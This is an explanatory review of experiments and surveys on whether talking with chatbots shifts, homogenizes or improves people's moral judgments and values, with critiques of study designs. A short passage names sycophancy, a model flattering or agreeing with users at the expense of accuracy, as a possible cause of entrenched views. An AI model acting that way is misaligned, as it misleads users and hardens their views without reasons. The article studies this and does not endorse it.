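# Does talking with AI systems improve, homogenize or merely shift people's moral views?

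## What would count as improving, homogenizing or shifting moral views?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on large amounts of text to produce language. A chatbot is an LLM that people converse with, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. People mostly use chatbots to look things up and get work done, but they also ask whether they treated a friend badly, what they owe an aging parent and how to vote. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured people's moral and political views before and after such conversations, and in several experiments the views changed. A change might improve people's views, make them more like everyone else's, or merely shift them, so that the new views are no better than the old. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and more than one can be true of the same conversation.

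### Where a chatbot's moral leanings come from

To build a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of a text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations, and then on judgments about which of two answers is better. Paid raters make some of these judgments, and other models make some by applying written principles. This training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer the raters and models preferred.

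Moral leanings can enter at every stage. Some countries and social groups wrote far more of the training text than others, and raters bring their own sense of what a considerate answer sounds like. Companies write down some of the values they want, but nobody writes a rule for what to say about a brother who won't repay a loan. The model's answer results from an enormous number of small adjustments. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that Maximilian Maier of University College London and colleagues found a leaning that developers are unlikely to have requested. The models they tested, now old ones, favored inaction and tended to answer "no", even when two versions of a dilemma were logically identical.

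Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, review a broader set of audits. Commercial models' answers tend to match the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations, and this skew persists across paraphrase and translation. The answers still vary with wording, though, and the values a model expresses in everyday use partly mirror the user's own. Audits of what chatbots write also can't establish that readers adopt the skew, which would take experiments on people.

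### How many people ask

Over a billion people use conversational AI each month, according to *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily.

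It is harder to say how many of them bring moral questions, because the big polls mostly cover related uses. In the Pew survey, one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 15% of Americans had used AI for personal advice, which must include many moral questions and many unrelated to morality. A May survey of people who use AI companions came a little closer. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 26% of these users had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with their bot. Companion users are a minority, though. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI Companion Poll* (2026) counted 1,000 of them among 4,031 people screened, so the 26% amounts to between 6 and 7% of everyone screened.

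The numbers are better for political guidance. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026. It found that 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) describes a May survey of 1,892 people, in which only 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for talking with friends, family or colleagues. Wording may explain some of the gap between 21% and 15%, since "AI" can include the summaries that search engines place above their results. Six in ten adults read those summaries, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

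In two studies with 695 US adults in 2025, Zheng and colleagues examined who turns to AI chatbots for moral advice more often. They asked, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", and participants answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Those who prayed and attended services more also sought moral advice from chatbots more often. The correlation was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources accounted for most of this link, so religious participants seem to have added chatbots to their other advisers rather than replaced them. Each study surveyed people only once, so neither can show that religious practice causes people to seek moral advice from chatbots.

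All of these figures rely on people's own reports, which may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had 52 regular users describe their chatbot use, then compared the descriptions with their chat histories, about 141,000 messages in total. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of personal request, and participants tended to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot for a judgment or a decision. If the wider public makes the same mistake, the poll figures are too low. The researchers also classified the personal questions in two public collections of conversations. When users wanted to understand someone or judge some conduct, in over 90% of messages they asked for an interpretation or a verdict, as in "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", rather than for considerations that might bear on the matter.

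*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes some people who use chatbots to think through ethical dilemmas and others who question whether AI should have any role in shaping moral or religious beliefs. In a Social Market Foundation poll of adults in Britain who had asked AI for advice about their personal lives or relationships, more than half said it had helped them more than friends or relatives did, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

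### Verdicts, principles and priorities

"Moral view" can mean several things, which can change separately. A verdict is a judgment about a particular case, for example that a mother did wrong when she read her teenage son's messages. A principle is a general rule, such as "parents may invade a child's privacy only to prevent serious harm." A value priority is the weight a person gives one value over another across many situations, such as safety over independence.

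Suppose a neighbor condemns the mother, then reverses that verdict after learning that a stranger had been threatening the boy. The neighbor's belief about the facts has changed, but their principle and priorities have not. Someone can also keep every verdict but come to base them on a different principle.

Researchers measure verdicts by describing a scenario and asking how acceptable the action was. They often measure priorities with a questionnaire, such as the 57-item one in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, which covers nineteen values in four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) has "values" in its title but measures verdicts on scenarios, which can change without anyone's priorities changing.

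Many experiments measure political attitudes, such as support for a policy or a candidate, rather than moral views. The two overlap but are not the same. For example, whether someone favors a higher minimum wage depends on how much they care about low-paid workers and on whether they expect the policy to put those workers out of work.

### Four kinds of change

A shift is any change, good or bad, in a person's view or a group's average view. Drift is a shift that better information or reasons do not explain. Homogenization is a decrease in how much people's views differ. Entrenchment is an increase in someone's confidence in a view they already held, without new reasons for it. Moral improvement is a change that makes moral views better by a stated standard. Philosophers have proposed several conflicting standards, so a claim of improvement has no definite meaning until someone states which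 standard is being used.

An example with six people makes the difference between the first two measurable. Each of them rates the statement "It is wrong to lie to a dying relative to spare them distress" from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). They answer 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9, an average of 5. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. Take each answer's distance from the average (4, 2, 0, 0, 2, 4), square the distances, average the squares to get about 6.7, and take the square root, which is about 2.6. Then something happens to the group:

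| What happens | The six answers afterward | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 2, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 5 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 8 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| The people at 1 and 9 trade places, as do those at 3 and 7 | 9, 7, 5, 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
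| The group splits into two camps | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4, 7.6, 7.6, 7.6 | 5 | 2.6 |

If every answer to a moral question rises by one point, the average rises but the spread stays the same. If the average is 5 and every answer moves halfway toward it, the spread halves but the average doesn't change. If every answer instead moves halfway toward 8, as might happen after people talk with a chatbot that leans that way, the average rises and the spread halves, so the group has both shifted and homogenized.

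The last two rows show that the average and standard deviation can miss large changes. When people trade places, four of the six change their minds, two of them by eight points, but both numbers stay the same, so a researcher would have to follow individuals to detect the change. Both numbers also stay the same when the group splits into two camps, although that is very different from having people all along the scale. The ends of the scale can also distort the standard deviation. If everyone tried to move up two points, the person at 9 would have to stop at 10, and that limit alone would lower the standard deviation to about 2.3.

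Neither number measures whether anyone's view improved. That depends on whether lying to the dying is wrong, or on how people arrived at their new answers, and the six ratings contain no information about either. The table also doesn't show entrenchment. If someone answers 7 before and after a conversation but goes from fairly sure to certain, researchers will detect the change only if they also ask about confidence. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, could cause this kind of entrenchment.

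The history of opinion about slavery shows how these changes can combine. A group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, when few other colonists objected to it. By the 1850s Americans disagreed about it so bitterly that a civil war was close. Today almost everyone condemns it. The average view moved a long way, which is a shift, and the range of views has narrowed sharply since the 1850s, which is homogenization. The change was also an improvement, by the standard that the interests of enslaved people count as much as anyone else's. Convergence is therefore not a loss in itself, but it isn't a good sign in itself either, because most colonists in 1688 agreed on the wrong answer. Growing disagreement can also be part of an improvement, as it was in the 1840s, before views converged.

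### How the experiments work

To show that a conversation caused a shift, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They assign participants to groups at random so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they do during the study. One group talks with the chatbot, and another, the control group, does something else. If the control group does nothing, a difference might come from the chatbot or from thinking about the subject for ten minutes. Rahman and colleagues had their control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations, which helps to separate the effect of conversing from the effect of reading AI-written material. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the control group had a neutral chat, which isolates the effect of the attempt to persuade. A follow-up survey then measures how much of the shift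 remains. Rahman and colleagues found that the shift had mostly gone by the next task, while the shifts in the persuasion study lasted two weeks.

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes. The most common, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When the six people each move up one point, the effect size is 1 divided by their standard deviation of 2.6, or about 0.39. Rahman and colleagues found differences of 0.31 to 0.43 points on their questionnaire, which came to effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51, so one standard deviation was about 0.84 points. Cohen's d compares only averages, so it would be zero if a group homogenized completely around its old average.

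Homogenization is also harder to detect than a shift, because small samples give a poor estimate of spread. If two groups of fifty people are drawn from the same population and their answers are roughly bell-shaped, one group's standard deviation will exceed the other's by a fifth or more about one time in five, by chance. Rahman and colleagues studied 200 people in four groups and found a common shift but no detectable convergence. That result is much stronger evidence against a dramatic narrowing than against a modest one.

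## Can a chatbot that argues for one side change moral judgments?

A chatbot that argues for one side can change moral judgments, at least for a while. In several experiments, people who had just read or discussed a chatbot's argument for one side judged moral dilemmas differently from people who had been given the opposite argument. It is much less certain how long the change lasts or whether it extends to other dilemmas.

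### ChatGPT's contradictory advice

The first evidence dates from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. The questions differed only in wording, but ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

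The researchers then gave US residents one of these answers to read and asked them about the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can hit a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

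The advice changed judgments of both versions, and in the bridge version it changed the majority view. Of those who read ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read its case against. Attributing the same text to an unnamed "moral advisor" made little difference. Four in five participants said they would have judged the same way without advice, but some of them must have been wrong. Advice was assigned at random, so the groups should have made about the same judgments without it. Yet the judgments participants said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

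Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people and got similar figures, 70% and 27%. They also gave some participants ChatGPT's recommendation without its arguments. For this group the figures were 77% and 23%, and chance could easily explain the small differences from the version with arguments. The arguments had no detectable effect of their own, so this shift looks like drift.

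In both experiments, the researchers kept only participants who could say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was. In the earlier one, that left 767 of 1,851. People who skimmed the advice may have been less affected by it, so excluding them may have made the effect look larger. Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so the results can't show whether the case for the sacrifice raised approval, the case against lowered it, or both.

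In a Japanese study, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) added a group that received no advice. About half of its 111 respondents approved of hitting the switch, and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Ikeda divided another 1,814 respondents between these two dilemmas and two non-moral tasks. Advice moved judgments about the switch but had no significant effect on judgments about pushing the stranger. With more than 100 people per condition, the study would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the one in the American study. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change a judgment that people make out of revulsion, or that Japanese participants may be harder to persuade on such a point. Ikeda also reports no exclusions like those in the American study, which could explain part of the difference. The unadvised group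 took a separate survey a few weeks earlier, but that doesn't explain why advice had no significant effect, because the groups that received opposite advice didn't clearly differ from each other either.

People may also resist advice that they think comes from a machine. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them. But these participants had to guess the source, and some may have attributed judgments to the AI because they already disliked them. Krügel and colleagues told people the source and found that advice had almost the same influence whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI.

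People in all of these trolley experiments read a single message about an emergency they are unlikely ever to face. ChatGPT had also stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time of the later paper. Two papers from 2026 report experiments with actual conversations.

### Five minutes of argument in Hong Kong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng of the University of Hong Kong and colleagues, used more ordinary wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. The 53 participants were 23 years old on average. In each of eight rounds, a participant read a scenario and rated how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud in Chinese while it answered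 in text, and rated the scenario again. In four rounds, the conversation was about the scenario. In the other four, a neutral chatbot asked questions such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

The chatbots ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The researchers' prompt described the persuasive chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but also told it which way to push the rating. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot was to lower it by citing mitigating factors, such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot was to raise it by citing considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The researchers forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing.

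Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the scenarios again without another conversation. The chatbot had argued for strictness with only 26 of them, based on their earlier ratings.

| Average immorality rating | Participants | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
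| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Right after the conversations, high ratings had fallen by half a point and low ratings had risen by a point and a quarter, while ratings in the neutral rounds had hardly changed. The verdicts moved closer together because the chatbot was instructed to push ratings toward the middle of the scale, so this result doesn't show whether ordinary chatbots make people's views more alike.

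Teng and colleagues also write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their own tests don't support this. Ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation in either the strict or the lenient direction. The average fell by a further 0.17 points in the leniency rounds, but it fell by the same amount in the neutral rounds. The claim rests on effect sizes, which rose from 1.58 to 2.27 for the strict direction, but these depend on which standard deviation is used. Dividing each change by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings gives 0.95 both times.

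Punishment ratings changed less. A modest overall effect right after the conversation had disappeared two weeks later, although the smaller group that the chatbot had pushed toward strictness did recommend more punishment at that point. The researchers note that they had told the chatbot to target views about immorality, not punishment.

They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likable and convincing. This evidence is weak because someone can find a chatbot pleasant and still notice that it is trying to persuade them, and it is unclear what participants meant by calling a chat about cats and dogs convincing. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been more informative.

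### Regression to the mean

The rule that set the chatbot's direction creates a larger problem, because extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle on their own. Suppose a student's opinion of the manager who promotes a relative varies between 5 and 8 from day to day, depending on mood and what comes to mind. If the first rating is an 8, the next will probably be lower, whatever anyone says in between. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any set of scores that researchers select for being high or low.

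Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how much moral ratings vary without a chatbot. They had 288 people, nearly all of them British, rate the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, on a scale from 1 to 7. Almost half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, so if the spread of ratings stays the same, a rating three points from the average will, on average, end up about two points from it.

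We can use this to estimate how much regression alone might have changed ratings in Hong Kong, where first ratings averaged about 6. The high ratings started about 1.4 points above that average, so moving a third of the way back would lower them by about 0.5 points. They actually fell by 0.67 over two weeks. The low ratings started about 2.9 points below the average, so regression would raise them by about 1 point, and they actually rose by about 1.5. These estimates are rough because the correlation comes from different people, scenarios and intervals, but they suggest that regression could account for much of the change at two weeks.

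The neutral rounds, as they stand, don't rule out regression to the mean. They mix high and low ratings, so when the high ones fall and the low ones rise, the average barely changes. The study's main summary measure has the same flaw. In the persuasion rounds, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, and for nearly all ratings that direction is toward the middle. In the neutral rounds, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Regression therefore adds up in the persuasion rounds but cancels out in the neutral ones.

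Teng and colleagues report a check for regression to the mean in their supplement. They split the neutral rounds into ratings above and below 5, then compared each set with the rounds in which the chatbot had pushed ratings from that side. Right after the conversation, only the ratings the chatbot had targeted had changed. This makes regression an unlikely explanation for the immediate effect. Regression should also be small over five minutes, because people remember the number they just gave.

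The evidence that the effect lasted is much less convincing. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral rounds fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets was shrinking. The supplement doesn't compare the change from first rating to last in both sets, which would show how much of the gap remained. For low ratings, the corresponding test was not significant.

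Reflection could also explain part of the immediate effect. Thinking about a case for five minutes might make people's ratings less extreme whichever way the chatbot argues, and participants in the neutral rounds spent that time on other subjects. A better design would randomly choose the chatbot's direction for each scenario, so that it sometimes had to argue for raising a rating of 7. The difference in results between the two directions would then measure the effect of the argument.

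### Process dissociation

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned which side a chatbot argued for. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One argued from deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong however much good they do. The other argued from utilitarian principles, on which the right act is the one with the best total consequences. The researchers wanted to find out whether people's inclinations would move toward the principles the chatbot argued from. This is hard to learn from trolley problems alone, because someone who refuses to push a stranger to save more people may have a strong aversion to harming people, or may care little about how many die.

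Process dissociation is a method for separating these two inclinations. Psychologists first developed it for memory research, and Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied it to moral judgment in 2013. It uses pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. This version is "incongruent" because aversion to causing harm favors staying on course, while concern for total consequences favors swerving. In the "congruent" version, a group of children stands in the old woman's place, so both inclinations favor staying on course.

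The method assumes that a person's utilitarian inclination decides the answer with probability U. When it does, they reject the harmful act in congruent dilemmas and accept it in incongruent ones. When it doesn't, their deontological inclination leads them to reject the act with probability D, in either kind of dilemma. If neither inclination decides, they accept it. So:

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

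P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

For example, suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 4 of 10 incongruent ones. Then U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and D is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. After talking with a chatbot, they still reject 9 of the congruent ones but now reject 7 of the incongruent ones, so U is 0.2 and D is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. They have become much more reluctant to accept harm, but the change in their scores is mostly a lower U, which suggests a weaker utilitarian inclination. For D to rise while U stayed at 0.5, they would have to reject more harmful acts in both kinds of dilemma. Rejecting 10 congruent and 5 incongruent ones would raise D to 1.

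In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) argue that it is hard to change D or U without affecting the other score, because the formula for D contains U. They also found that the scores are unreliable for individuals. They gave the dilemmas to 1,010 people, repeatedly split the dilemmas in half at random and scored each half. The scores from the two halves correlated at only about 0.3, even after a correction for the shorter test. Some people may also have read the dilemmas differently than intended, since over a quarter accepted torture even where it would only prevent property damage. Errors like these can cancel out in group averages, so the method is better suited to comparing groups than to describing individuals.

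Ludwig and colleagues also note that a high score doesn't necessarily mean someone is explicitly committed to deontology or utilitarianism. The method measures a pattern in people's verdicts, not the principles they would state if asked.

### A deontological and a utilitarian chatbot

In their first study, Lyu and colleagues had participants judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each participant discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Of the original 160 participants, 34 did not complete all three sessions, and the final sample was 124. The scores below are evidently standardized, since D could not otherwise be negative, so a change of 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

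| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no significant effect on the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers didn't assign chatbots based on people's scores, and the two groups started out almost the same, so regression to the mean doesn't plausibly explain these differences. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study offers.

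But the study had no group without a chatbot. The difference between the groups is well supported, but we can't tell how much of each group's change came from its chatbot and how much from judging the same dilemmas again. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that the utilitarian shift is more durable, because only the deontological one weakened significantly. The declines were 0.16 and 0.23, a small difference, and they don't report testing whether it could be due to chance.

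The second study, with 274 US participants, included a control group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Relative to that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations, and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. Both chatbots moved people, but in opposite directions, so the shifts can't both be improvements by a standard that favors one theory over the other. The deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75, so its effect was less selective than in the first study, as one would expect from the criticism by Kunnari and colleagues.

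### Did participants internalize the principles?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalized the chatbots' arguments and did not merely go along with them. The two-week results count against politeness as an explanation, since participants gave their final answers with no chatbot present. But they were answering the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed one by one. Someone who remembered deciding that the driver shouldn't swerve could give that answer again without having adopted any principle. The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory. That may be true of an argument's details, but a decision about whether the driver should run over an old woman is easier to remember. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have tested more directly whether participants had internalized the arguments.

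In the second study, participants also read 11 policy proposals right after the dilemmas, on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and military service. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. These ratings measure political attitudes rather than moral views. According to Lyu and colleagues, the deontological chatbot made people more deontological, and this reduced their agreement with 10 of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction was about half a point, for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

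These results are indirect effects from a mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates. The first is how much the chatbot raised deontological inclination. The second is how much lower participants with a stronger deontological inclination tended to rate a policy than others in their group. Because participants were randomly assigned, the first estimate can be read as causal, but the second can't. Religious participants, for example, might both reject harmful acts in the dilemmas more often and oppose abortion, without either view causing the other. An indirect effect can also appear when the chatbot has no overall effect on support for a policy, because the chatbot may also affect support in another way that cancels it out. The simplest test is whether people who talked with the deontological chatbot supported the policies less than the control group did, but that comparison isn't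 in the paper's main text.

The dilemmas may also cover the same subjects as the policies. Lyu and colleagues cite a set of dilemmas published by Conway and Gawronski as the basis of their method, and that set includes dilemmas about abortion, torture and vaccines. The policies include abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and the use of torture in interrogating terrorists. If participants had just discussed abortion with a chatbot, a change in their support for abortion rights would be weak evidence that they had applied a general principle to a new subject.

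The estimated effects on policy support don't follow party lines. They were negative both for banning most private gun ownership and for allowing torture. Lyu and colleagues explain this as a preference for inaction: people who worry more about doing wrong themselves may see approving a new policy as the riskier choice. But the researchers presented all 11 policies as new, so a habit of saying no would produce the same result. Participants might have picked up that habit over 20 conversations about whether to reject a harmful act. Describing some of the policies as existing laws up for repeal would help tell these explanations apart, since a preference for inaction would then favor keeping the law, while a habit of saying no would lower support for the repeal.

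## Do chatbots that take no side still move people's values?

Chatbots that take no side can still move people's values, at least for a few minutes. The best evidence is an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who instructed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything. People who talked with one of these chatbots then gave more weight to personal success than people who had read a fixed AI-written text. The difference had nearly vanished by the next dilemma.

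### Schwartz's circle of values

The questionnaire in this experiment comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges its nineteen values in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbors and give less priority to the values opposite it. Openness to change (freedom, novelty and pleasure) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). Openness to change and self-enhancement form the personal side of the circle, and the other two groups form the social side.

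Each of the 57 items describes someone by what matters to them, such as being very successful. Participants rate how much that person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split the questionnaire into three sets of 19 items, so that nobody would answer the same item twice. Each set has seven items on the personal side, ten on the social side, and two that fall between groups and don't count toward the main score:

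personal focus = average of the seven personal ratings − average of the ten social ratings

Someone who averages 3.9 on the personal items and 4.3 on the social ones scores −0.4. Rating every item half a point higher would not change the score, so it measures priorities rather than a habit of giving high ratings.

### Three dilemmas and one conversation

In each of three rounds, the 200 participants, all US adults, read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in one set of the questionnaire. One dilemma was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers the current one. Another was about an 18-year-old who wants to become a personal trainer but whose stepfather wants him to study law. The third was about a 23-year-old who has signed a lease two hours away, although his family relies on him for rent and the care of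 a younger sibling. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas.

The study used AI only in the second round. Fifty people talked with each chatbot, for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The researchers called the chatbot a "thinking partner" and instructed it not to promote values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same message, which asked for the main things to consider. The remaining fifty people, the control group, read a text of about 350 words that the researchers had assembled from the three models' output. It restated only the considerations already in the Reddit post.

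Before the second round, all four groups averaged between −0.29 and −0.47, slightly on the social side. Afterward, the three chatbot groups were on the personal side. Relative to the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. A participant would move about that far by rating two or three of the seven personal items one point higher and changing nothing else. Most of the increase was in self-enhancement. Ratings of self-transcendence fell by 0.2 points at most, so participants didn't report caring much less about other people.

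We can conclude that having the conversation caused this shift, but not that the chatbots' leanings did. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second round and also wrote messages. Someone who spends ten minutes typing about a stranger's career may start thinking about success whatever the chatbot replies. Adding a group that talked with another person, or wrote notes alone for the same time, would help separate these explanations.

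One task later, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the narrowing happened because the chatbot groups fell back, and the rest because the control group rose. With fifty people per group, the study could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.2 points. Still, most of the effect had gone within minutes. If participants had found good reasons to value achievement more, those reasons should have mattered for the next dilemma too, so the shift looks more like drift than a considered change of mind. We can't tell from this study what happens to someone who has such conversations every day.

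### A common direction without agreement

On Schwartz's circle, the directions of the average changes in the three chatbot groups were within about 10 degrees of one another. Rahman and colleagues also tested for homogenization by measuring how far each participant's priorities were from their group's average. Right after the conversations, that distance had not shrunk significantly in any chatbot group, but the test could reliably detect only a decrease of roughly a quarter or more.

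After the third round, the researchers found that chatbot users had become more alike, relative to the control group, in how far apart they rated their values, but not detectably more alike in which values they put first. For example, two people can both put achievement above tradition while one rates the two values far apart and the other rates them nearly the same. By the definition used here, this is a limited form of homogenization. It appeared only after the average shift had faded, and about half of it came from the control group becoming more varied, so the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

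The written advice also became no more uniform in the chatbot groups than in the control group. Participants did reuse words and ideas from their own chatbot's messages, and their advice matched those messages more closely than it matched what the same chatbot told someone else about the same dilemma. But the chatbots had told different people somewhat different things.

### Do models lean toward personal focus?

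Rahman and colleagues suggest that the common direction comes from the Western leaning that earlier audits found in commercial models. People in Western countries tend to put more weight on autonomy and achievement than people elsewhere.

This explanation is incomplete because the participants were Americans. A chatbot that mirrored average American priorities might move an Indonesian user toward personal focus, but it isn't clear why it would move Americans that way. The models would have to favor personal focus more than Americans do, and the paper reports no measure of which values the chatbots' replies emphasized. The three models were also given the same instructions, opening question and dilemmas, any of which could have led them to move participants in the same direction.

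Other audits found the opposite leanings. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than the people's. In the other moral dilemmas, the models showed the preference for inaction already mentioned, which Cheung and colleagues found again in a second study with 490 people. In the job dilemma, doing nothing means staying in the city the partner prefers, so both leanings should have moved Rahman's participants toward the social side, at least in that dilemma.

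A model that often recommends inaction may favor inaction in general, or it may rate the particular action as wrong. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by asking about each case twice. In one version, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you object. A model that answers "no" both times, neither asking nor objecting, leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its answers reflect a preference for inaction rather than a view about what should happen to the deer.

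Eight models answered "no" to both versions of a case in between 6% and 55% of 218 cases. In all three families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model did so less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but had the opposite problem more than any other model, choosing to intervene in both versions 23% of the time. The researchers had selected cases on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and these produced more double "no" answers (30% on average) than a random sample of all their cases (17%). Because of this selection, and because none of the eight is among today's strongest models, the figures are poor estimates of how often current chatbots do this in ordinary use.

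A similar leaning appears in political advice. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment in which Seth Wynes and colleagues at the University of Waterloo asked six chatbots about policy trade-offs. One was whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would lose 1% of their emissions savings. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already policy. Across 28,800 responses, chatbots supported going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time and with new ones 34% of the time. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

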